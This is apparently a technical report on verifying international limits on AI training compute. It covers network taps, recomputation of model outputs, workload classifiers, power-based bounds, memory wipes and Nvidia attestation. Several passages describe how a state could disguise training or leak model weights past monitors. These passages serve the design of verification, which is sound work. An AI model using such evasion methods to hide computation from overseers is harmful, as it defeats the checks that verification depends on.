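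| Whistleblowers | Staff report false declarations or secret jobs | Staff report secret sites | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | The same | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | The same | Hard for third parties to check |

The six layers are not fully independent. A tap or sensor provides no information about a cluster it isn't attached to, so Baker and colleagues add chip tracking or locked servers to complete those two layers. Both layers may also need the same kind of trusted computers to analyse their data. If states cannot agree on how to track chips or secure those computers, both layers could fail together.

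In the sensor layer, a verifier would compare a cluster's power use, speed and other physical signs with what the declared work should need. A fixed percentage error in the resulting estimate becomes less acceptable as data centres grow. If the estimate is accurate to within 10%, a tenth of the capacity of the first section's cluster of 30,000 H100s is about 10^25 FLOP over 96 days. In a cluster of a million H100s, it is more than 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the first section's example of a large run. Baker and colleagues think keeping errors small may require one sensor or tap for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

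The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. They also work better when projects involve many people, as large AI projects do. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and automation will probably reduce the number of people it needs. Baker and colleagues conclude that staff-based methods can offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

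### A simple device in each building and one trusted data centre

An inspector can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing by standing beside it. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes that the parties install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a mutually verified data centre that can analyse confidential data without revealing it. This division makes sense because a rival can vet a device with one narrow job more easily than a general-purpose computer, and the complicated analysis can take place in a facility that both sides have checked.

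The Oxford researchers deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might cover even that work. They still think states could verify rules for data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort, though not today.

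Choosing where to put the trusted facility is difficult. If it is on neutral ground, the prover has to send its secrets there. Cankaya prefers to put a small evaluation cluster in each of the prover's own buildings so that no confidential data has to travel, but every additional cluster is another place where data could leak to the verifier.

### From the cable to an agreed answer

Cankaya's 2026 architecture collects evidence with network taps, devices that copy or hash the data passing along a cable. Data centres have two broad kinds of traffic. "North-south" traffic enters or leaves the building and includes files, users' questions and the model's answers. "East-west" traffic passes between machines inside and includes the very large volume of intermediate results that accelerators exchange during training.

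Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the north-south links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Optical taps on the east-west links would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample traffic randomly because there is too much to record in full. Some links inside server racks use copper, which is harder to tap and would require help from network equipment makers. The basic technology is familiar, and the German stock exchange already uses taps to record and time-stamp its trading traffic.

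In the Cankaya architecture, the taps work continuously. When a user's question reaches a monitored group of servers and an answer goes back along the same cable, the tap hashes the passing data in batches without interpreting it. The hashes leave on an optical fibre, and a splitter sends the same signal to the prover and the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the verifier's tap is sending nothing else. The prover also stores the original data, called the plaintext, and records which hashes belong to which piece of work.

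The verifier now has a record that it cannot read and the prover cannot change. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated evaluation cluster in the prover's building. The prover must supply the matching plaintext, along with the model and settings it used. The cluster contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks that the plaintext matches the hash, reruns the computation, compares the result with the recorded answer, and tests whether the work was within the rules. If all the verdicts agree, the cluster sends out a very short answer, and both sides can see everything that was sent.

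Recomputation needs fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya would therefore have a small, simple device supervise each fast chip. The device gives the chip the inputs of the calculation but withholds the answer that the prover recorded, so a compromised chip could match the record only by doing the calculation. For an exact match, the chip also has to add numbers in the same order as the original chips, because the order affects rounding. The prover therefore has to log details such as the chip model, the software version and how many requests it processed together.

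If the prover cannot produce plaintext that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the record, the parties have to investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the cluster and the parties also have to investigate.

The architecture relies on control over the building instead of trust in the chips. The verifier must continuously monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch, the cabling, and any radio or sound signals from the servers. A government may find this harder to accept than a new chip, particularly at a military site. Cankaya leaves the secure installation of the system for later work, although installation could take longer than building the taps.

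The worked example also concerns inference, which is easier to monitor than training. A few hundred accelerators can serve a model by themselves, so a tap around that group records everything relevant. Monitoring a training run may require a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it. Coverage of training is the least developed part of the design, and it is the part that matters most for an agreement that limits training compute.

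### What a traffic-hashing gateway would cost

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for a device at the edge of the data centre. Besides hashing the traffic, the device would overwrite spare fields in the data packets and send the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the timing could carry a hidden message. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device needs, and neither side could choose the result.

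The prover has to keep the plaintext for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. In the least efficient case, the data centre sends each token in its own 200-byte message:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4×10^10 bytes a second

4×10^10 × 3.15×10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26×10^18 bytes a year

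That would fill about 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 per drive, they would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre this size. This estimate leaves out the servers that hold the drives and any backup copies, but it also assumes no compression, so storage looks affordable.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. It could consist of one server running a model, one gateway and one verification server. The estimate is plausible for a first prototype, since engineers have already built most of the components for other purposes, but it does not cover attacks by a professional red team, mass production or the guarded building around the device. So far, the researchers have reported a software simulation that handled about 39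 megabits a second. Their example data centre would need 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much, although other researchers have built traffic-cleaning hardware for 100-gigabit links.

A tap at the edge is meant to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving the building unnoticed, but it does not stop the computation itself. The design has a large gap, because small variations in a model's output could be either harmless rounding differences or hidden data. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a 200,000-chip data centre could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Exact recomputation would close most of the gap, so the gateway's security depends on how accurately the evaluation cluster can reproduce the original work.

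### How many records to check

The verifier can't recompute everything without a second data centre of similar size. Random sampling makes this unnecessary, by the same rule that applies to inspecting chips for tampering. If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier makes 3,000 independent checks, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 1 − 0.0497 ≈ 95%

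With 1,000 checks the probability drops to 63%, and with 300 it drops to 26%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,000 checks are as informative about ten billion records as about ten million.

The result holds only if the verifier chooses the samples after the prover has committed to the records, and if every check of a false record detects that it is false. If the checks detect only half of the false records sampled, 3,000 checks give a 78% chance of detection.

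More importantly, the 0.1% is a share of the records, which is a poor guide to the share of computing. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks while sending little data in or out of the building, so it might account for far less than 0.1% of the records there. The verifier therefore still has to confirm that the declared work fills the chips' available time, and a 10% error in that check would matter far more than the 0.1% in the sampling calculation.

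If the verifier checks only small samples, zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace its own computers in the prover's building. These cryptographic proofs let the prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, but they are very slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 28 accelerators, a tiny part of a large data centre, could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Frontier models would take more computation to check, and current proofs do not reproduce the exact rounding of the original calculation. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option until the technology matures.

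### Deterrence and false alarms

An agreement can deter cheating without making it impossible if the cheater must remain hidden. Cankaya borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary will not cheat when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If exposure would harm a state twice as much as a secret run would benefit it, a detection probability above 50% should be enough.

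Repeated checks help because the cheater has to escape all of them. An audit with a 20% chance of exposing a continuing violation has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) of exposing it within a year if it is repeated independently each month. The real chance could be lower, because the audits may share a weakness and a state can rehearse its methods in private on a copy of the equipment. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model may also accept even a 95% risk of discovery, or simply leave the agreement. Verification could still give the other parties a warning.

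False alarms limit how many checks a verifier can usefully run. If each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing by accident, an audit of 3,000 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, and daily audits would do so on about 95 days a year. Daily audits would average less than one false alarm a year only if the accidental failure rate were below about one in a million.

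Repeating a failed check would clear up many random faults, but some would remain. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of investigations that would end by attributing each failure to error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that a cluster pause or impose partial penalties. Each step may require the prover to reveal more, so a verifier could benefit from causing faults on purpose. Even a missing answer from the evaluation cluster can reveal one bit of information. The parties would therefore need to limit faults from the verifier's equipment too.

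### Clusters that nobody declared

All of this equipment, like meters on chips, covers only declared buildings. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their design, which is probably the largest gap in off-chip verification.

A chip register would narrow the gap. Baker and colleagues propose recording the owner and location of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, and inspecting random samples. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1% of registered chips are missing from their declared locations, inspectors who ask to see 3,000 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. However, 0.1% of 20 million chips is 20,000, and 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 145 days. The register would have to be extremely accurate to rule out even one such run. Ordinary losses and record-keeping mistakes would also look like diversion.

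The register would miss chips that nobody entered, which may include many already sold. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods, including inspections of chip factories to establish how many chips they make. Comparing production with the register would expose missing entries, at least for new chips. The other methods range from satellite images and intelligence, which need little or no cooperation, to visits that need the inspected country's permission.

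Inspectors can also examine building plans and visit sites during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities, but they first need to know where the sites are. Satellites miss small sites and are much less useful for clusters underground or inside ordinary industrial buildings. Intelligence agencies are therefore important, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Suppliers of specialised power and cooling equipment may hold useful records, and construction workers may report a suspicious project. These sources can direct inspectors to a site, but none can guarantee that every site has been found.

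Spreading training across many sites makes undeclared sites harder to find, since each can be too small to attract attention. At declared sites, it gives the verifier more evidence about the run, because chips in different buildings have to exchange data over outside links, and traffic that would have stayed inside one data centre now passes through the taps at the edge. However, the verifier must equip and guard many more buildings. Baker and colleagues expect chip tracking and whistleblower programmes to remain useful against a run divided among small clusters. If developers could train frontier models on thousands of consumer devices, the technical layers would lose much of their value, and the verifier would have to rely mainly on people.

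Scher (2024) argues in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for immature technology if governments have enough political will. This seems right for suspected sites, but access is less helpful when nobody suspects the site. A government willing to admit inspectors anywhere may also already be easier to trust than most.

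### Inside or outside the chip

On-chip checks have two advantages. They can observe code and data directly, whereas outside equipment has to infer what the chips are doing from traffic, power use and recomputed samples. They also stay with the chip when someone moves it. Unlike a tap, a licence check could stop a chip from working even in a building that inspectors never find.

Off-chip equipment suits existing chips. Each side can choose a supplier it trusts, keep the devices simple, and replace faulty ones without discarding an expensive accelerator. Baker and colleagues caution that even dedicated security devices have a poor record, and that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the prover shares the keys. The strongest taps, which would record all communication between accelerators, need hardware changes that only the chip and network companies can make. These taps therefore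 face some of the same delays as a new chip.

For an agreement in the next few years, off-chip equipment at declared sites is on balance the better option, supported by chip tracking, inspections and intelligence. On-chip licences would become more useful as new chips replaced old ones, especially against hidden clusters, if the parties could accept the risk of giving someone the power to switch the chips off. Researchers are still pursuing both routes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that covered confidential computing, recomputation and analog sensors. The off-chip route is easier to try on existing machines. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot of taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

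## Laboratory tests of workload checks

Recomputation can expose false records only if honest work gives the same result when repeated. On AI chips, the results often differ slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which engineers put the same question to the same model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding, which depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order varies with the chip, the software and the load. A language model scores every possible next token and then picks one, so a tiny difference can change which token it picks when the top scores are close, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

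Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove this noise if the chip and the rest of the software also stay the same. A verifier who uses different chips has to tolerate some noise.

### Separating noise from substitution

DiFR, short for divergence from reference, measures the size of each disagreement. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the two sides first agree on a seed that makes their computers draw the same random numbers. The verifier then feeds the whole recorded answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it again, and gives each token a score:

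d = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

Here ℓ is the model's rating of a token, g is the random number drawn for that token, and T is a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. The letter v marks the token the verifier would have picked, and c marks the one in the record. If they are the same token, d is zero. If the verifier gets 5.30 for its own choice and 5.29 for the recorded one, the gap d is 0.01, and rounding is a plausible explanation. A gap of 2 suggests a different model or different settings.

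A single token is weak evidence, because more than 98% of tokens match when both sides are honest, and often more than 95% still match when the provider has slightly altered the model. So the verifier averages the scores over a batch of tokens. To set the threshold, it first runs honest work on every combination of chip and software that the parties accept, and measures how high noise alone pushes the average. It flags only batches whose average is higher than that.

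Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia A100 and H200 chips and about a million tokens for each set-up. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method almost always detected within 300 tokens that a model had been compressed to 4-bit numbers. Detecting a subtler change, which compressed only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The largest model was harder to check when the provider used A100s and the verifier used H200s, because normal differences between the chips hid the smallest alterations.

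One legitimate software package differed from the others about as much as the compressed working memory did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Parties to a treaty would also have to decide which chips and programs to accept, and each one they add raises the threshold and leaves more room for a substitution.

A second version also compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. This version can show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Both versions need the model's weights, which is why the designs in the previous section run the recomputation in a guarded cluster.

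These experiments mostly imitated faults and cost-cutting. In the one simple attempt at deception, DiFR still worked and a cruder score failed, but this is little evidence of how DiFR would perform against a state that can practise for months. The 1% false alarm rate is also far too high for a treaty's repeated audits, so the verifier would need a stricter threshold and probably larger batches.

Recomputation also needs a genuine record of what passed along the cable. Amodo lists packet-hashing among its projects but gives no measurements in its overview, so the 39 megabits a second from the simulation described earlier is still the figure to use.

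### Replaying a training run

Training is harder to repeat than inference because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so small differences build up. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings. To limit how much the differences grow, the verifier re-runs selected short stretches, each from one saved point to the next, and accepts a stretch if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

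Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, also checks whether the declared data produced the model. The training transcripts in Shavit's snapshot scheme are a related idea. Later researchers found that early versions of these proofs were not robust against deliberate forgery.

In April 2026 Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, although it is one of those a treaty would most need. DiFR's measurements cover only inference. An online commenter on Cankaya's system overview recommends starting with inference checks and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. But such an audit doesn't establish how much computing went into a model.

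Zero-knowledge proofs are already slow for inference and would be slower for training, which takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token. Frontier training runs process trillions of tokens, so a verifier could ask for proofs of only a tiny sample.

### Telling training from other work

A simpler check identifies only what kind of work a chip is doing. Inference runs data forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip's power draw shows a recognisable dip during that step.

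Policy papers usually quote 95% accuracy for such classifiers, a figure obtained with cooperative users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) traces it to classifiers built on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which covers more than 3,000 workloads. The paper reports that the classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures. Ansari repeats the figure as accuracy in identifying training, which may be a different task.

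Ansari also noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Four studies have since tried. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used Nvidia chips' own readings, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the readings of a meter on a whole data centre.

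| Test | Hardware and sample | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia chip models, up to eight chips together; 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detection for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
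| Kimpson | One H200; 23.4 hours of recordings | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which one side invented disguises and the other retrained the classifier. Once the classifier had been retrained on a disguise, it always detected that disguise. It did worst on unfamiliar disguises from an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Its accuracy against an uncooperative owner therefore depends on how well the verifier has anticipated the owner's disguises, which a state can develop in private. The result also assumes that the owner cannot falsify the chip's readings. Preventing that would require protected hardware that does not yet exist.

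An external probe avoids that assumption, but someone has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that their four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful disguise would make a forbidden run take longer or require more chips. Their models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and each ran on one chip.

Kimpson's monitor learns the declared work from recordings and flags anything else. It doesn't need examples of hidden training, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how training might be disguised. It raised an alarm a median of three seconds after hidden training began. However, an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and the monitor responds to a physics simulation much as it does to training.

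The recordings are the weak point of this method. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of them, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly whenever that work ran, which inspectors would notice. When the recordings contained some undeclared training, the monitor could miss hidden training. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with work they know to be training. The low false alarm count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip was active for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The data are consistent with up to about six false alarms per hour of active inference. Kimpson used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not try the disguise that had been hardest to detect in the other two studies.

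The simulated meter detects large training runs from a regular rise and fall in the whole building's power use, which occurs because the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second. The strongest disguise hid this pattern in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a day of observation still detected most runs. In small training experiments, the same disguise increased the computing needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector, and real data centres may be noisier than the simulation.

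### How much computing a power reading rules out

Checking a limit on training compute also requires measuring how much computation was done, which a classifier doesn't do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how closely energy use tracks computation on Nvidia A100s. One operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about a 25-fold range. Most of the variation came from the number format, and some from the data. The same energy reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

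Suppose the verifier has already confirmed that the declared work ran in 16-bit format. Each declared operation could still have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If the declared work filled a fraction h of the chip's capacity, the unexplained energy leaves room for hidden work of up to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

as a fraction of that capacity. The 0.51 is the cheapest hidden operation they measured, in picojoules, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves 1 − h of the time free, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the second limit is 2 × (1 − h). The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both come to 1.16. In the worst case, the meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in 16-bit format.

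That bound combines several worst cases that may never occur together. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy of an honest run while hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. For the cluster in the first section, with 30,000 H100s running for 96 days, 41% of the peak would be about 10^26 FLOP, as much as a whole frontier run. This comparison is rough because the test used an A100 and the hidden operations were 8-bit, which Kimpson and colleagues don't consider viable for pre-training a frontier model. If hidden work has to be 16-bit, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

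Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own hardware could narrow the range of energy per operation and lower the bound to about 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lower it to 0.059, or about 1.5×10^25 FLOP in the example cluster. But to reach either figure, the verifier must know the chip's clock speed and voltage, which no deployable method provides. Without them, re-running the work leaves the bound near 1. A power meter is therefore useful alongside recomputation, but it is a poor substitute for a meter that counts operations.

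### Wiping a server's memory

An undeclared training run has to store its unfinished model somewhere. If inspectors could erase a cluster's memory between jobs and let the owner reload only approved material, the model would be lost. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with a way to prove the erasure to a verifier who doesn't trust the machine.

The verifier sends a random seed, and the machine calculates values from it until they fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. Every value depends on many earlier ones, so a machine that had used some of that memory for something else could not recalculate a missing value in time. The processor in the test could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and the design ensures that recalculating a missing value requires at least 65,536.

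The engineers first erased more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached drive. From speeds measured on an H200 server, they estimate that erasing one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Disks are much slower. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, so at that rate a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about 24 hours.

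Amodo Design estimated that wiping 15 terabytes would take 24 hours, scaling up from one drive. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this. An outside reader extrapolated from Amodo's estimates of memory that cannot be wiped and concluded that more than 100 terabytes in a rack would remain unwiped. Some accounts present both figures as results of wiping a rack, which Amodo did not do. Amodo expects a stripped-down operating system to leave less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) unwiped, but has not yet shown this on a GB200.

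The wipe would also have to cover every connected machine at once, since data could otherwise move from one to another, and network switches have memory too. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a data centre's computing time. A 24-hour wipe would be practical only rarely, so the method probably depends on keeping disks out of the monitored racks.

### From a few chips to 100,000

Recomputation is the easiest of these checks to extend to a large cluster, because the sample it needs barely grows with the number of chips. But a 100,000-chip cluster may contain several generations of chips and software, which would increase how much recomputed results can differ without any cheating.

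Monitors on individual chips produce false alarms in proportion to the number of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training, so on 100,000 chips doing only inference, it would flag about 3,060 at any time. Inspectors can't investigate them all, so they would have to watch the total number of flags. If each chip's errors were independent, this would make a large cluster easier to check than a single chip. Chance would typically move the total by only about 55, while a hidden run on 3,000 chips, using a disguise that the classifier catches 43% of the time, would add about 1,200.

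The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the chips run the same software. An update that raised the false alarm rate from 3.1% to 4.3% would add about 1,200 flags. A disguise that hides training from the monitor on one chip will probably hide it on the other 2,999. Tests on one or eight chips cannot measure how often such shared errors occur. Measuring this would take months of recordings from a large working cluster, preferably while a red team tries to hide training on it.

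Some effects of scale favour the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, because communication between the chips revealed it, although they tested no more than eight at a time. Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether power checks work when many chips share one meter, because the owner can choose how to spread the work among them. The negative laboratory results probably carry over to larger scales better than the positive ones. If energy readings cannot exclude a large amount of hidden work on one A100 in a laboratory, they are unlikely to do so for 100,000 chips. But a monitor that caught all 188 hidden episodes on one H200 could still fail in a building where thousands of chips serve many models at once.

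## What attestation on chips already sold can prove

Data centres already use AI chips that sign reports about themselves. Nvidia opened its online checking service for H100s to general use in July 2023, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. The service is part of confidential computing, which runs code and data in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Nvidia built it for cloud customers. For example, a hospital that wants to run a model on patient records in someone else's data centre can check the machine before sending them.

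### From the factory key to a signed result

Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. If that block holds, a firmware measurement taken at start-up stays accurate until then.

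A GPU gets its instructions and data from an ordinary processor (CPU), so the customer needs protection there too. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and encrypt its memory with keys that the CPU manages. The cloud company's software starts and stops the virtual machine but cannot read its contents. An older Intel feature, SGX, protects single applications. Ansari considers TDX more useful for governance because it could isolate an entire training job, and treats SGX as a warning because researchers repeatedly found flaws in it.

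Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware, and the two then encrypt what they send each other. The GPU receives a nonce and returns signed measurements. A verifier compares these with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its firmware and driver, and checks that the certificates are still valid. The customer can run these checks in the protected virtual machine or send the evidence to Nvidia's online service, which returns a signed result. If the checks pass, the customer releases its secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model.

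Nvidia therefore supplies the key, the firmware, the reference values and often the verdict. Intel offers a combined check of CPU and GPU, but it examines only the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's to Nvidia. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have drafted a common format for such combined results in Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). A common format makes results easier to exchange, but a rival state would still have to trust an American manufacturer.

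### What the report contains

The current version of the result has 31 entries for each GPU, all listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. Many concern certificates, and the table compares the rest with what a treaty verifier would want to know.

| Question | Answer in the GPU's result |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Model, unique identifier and certificate status |
| What is it running at the lowest level? | Firmware and driver versions, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's reference values |
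| Are its protections on? | Whether secure start-up and debugging tools are on or off |
| Is the report new? | Whether the nonce matches |
| What is it connected to? | Optionally, identifiers for its links to switches in the same system |
| What model or program is it running, and why? | None |
| How many operations has it done? | None |
| Where is it? | None |
| What other chips are in the building? | None |

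Valid attestation results from all 30,000 chips in the cluster described in the first section would therefore look the same whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Nvidia tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

The feature also makes metering harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an outsider could use them to infer what the customer is doing. Some proposals would use these counters to estimate training compute. A development mode keeps them available, but Nvidia intends it for engineers tuning their programs. A treaty version would need to read the counters inside the protected area and release only an approved total.

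The CPU's evidence could fill part of the gap because it covers the software in the virtual machine. If both sides agreed on a logging program, and every server proved that it started with that program in place, the program could record the code, the data and the amount of computing, and sign a summary. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, calls this directly attested record generation, and thinks it would give very strong guarantees but be expensive and sometimes impractical at scale.

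The logging program would have to correctly identify the work it records. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Even if trustworthy system software can see a chip's programs and memory, someone still has to work out what the code does and where the model and data are, any of which the prover may have disguised. Attestation proves which logger is running, but the accuracy of the log depends on how well the logger is written.

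Confidential mode is also optional. The owner turns it on before the machine starts, and the GPU works normally without it. A cloud customer can refuse to send data to a machine that fails the check, but a treaty verifier has no data to withhold. The agreement would therefore have to require reports from every declared chip and specify what happens when a report is missing.

A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. Nvidia warned that this repair changes the measurements, which causes older drivers to report a mismatch. A newer driver fixes the problem. Under a treaty, though, the first such failures would have looked like evidence of cheating, and the innocent explanation would have come from the manufacturer.

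### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia's documents show a series of extensions, beginning in August 2024, that let confidential computing support work on several GPUs at once. Ansari's April 2026 statement that it did not yet support such work was therefore already out of date. Ansari relied on the 2025 FlexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues.

Nvidia's checking service gained an early version of multi-GPU attestation in August 2024 and a stable one that October. Nvidia then released a mode for Hopper servers that puts eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them into one protected virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not among the GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, has circuits that encrypt traffic among the GPUs too, but in August 2025 Nvidia's release notes still offered confidential computing on Blackwell's B200 for only one GPU at a time. A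 user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working, and Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for multi-GPU use.

The Rubin generation extends the protected area to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale platform to protect CPUs, GPUs and the links between them together. Nvidia says the rack is in full production. At the CC Summit in June 2026, Nvidia presented a solution for several machines and said it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

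Cloud services may offer less than the chips allow. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* states that the Confidential Space service is limited to a single GPU, and that the token's entry for the GPU's confidential mode attests only to the driver, not the whole device.

| Generation | Largest protected unit in Nvidia's documents | Traffic between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight-GPU server | Not encrypted |
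| Blackwell | Eight-GPU server | Encrypted |
| Rubin | 72-GPU rack | Encrypted |

A rack is still small compared with the hardware used for a frontier training run. Even with 72 GPUs, each ten times as fast as an H100, it would need about 11 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs would contain 3,750 eight-GPU servers or 417 racks, each with its own results. The verifier would have to combine those results and work out which machines took part in the same run.

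GPU reports can include optional link identifiers that show which switches each GPU connects to, and Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* includes a matching entry that lists the GPUs connected to each switch. A verifier who collects both can reconstruct the wiring inside one machine and notice a GPU that is connected but has sent no report. This works only for machines that the owner has declared.

Encryption between chips is good for customers, but it makes outside monitoring harder because anyone analysing data from a network tap needs the keys. As data centres adopt the newer modes, tap designers may have to get those keys through the same attested software that the taps were meant to make unnecessary.

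### What the protection costs

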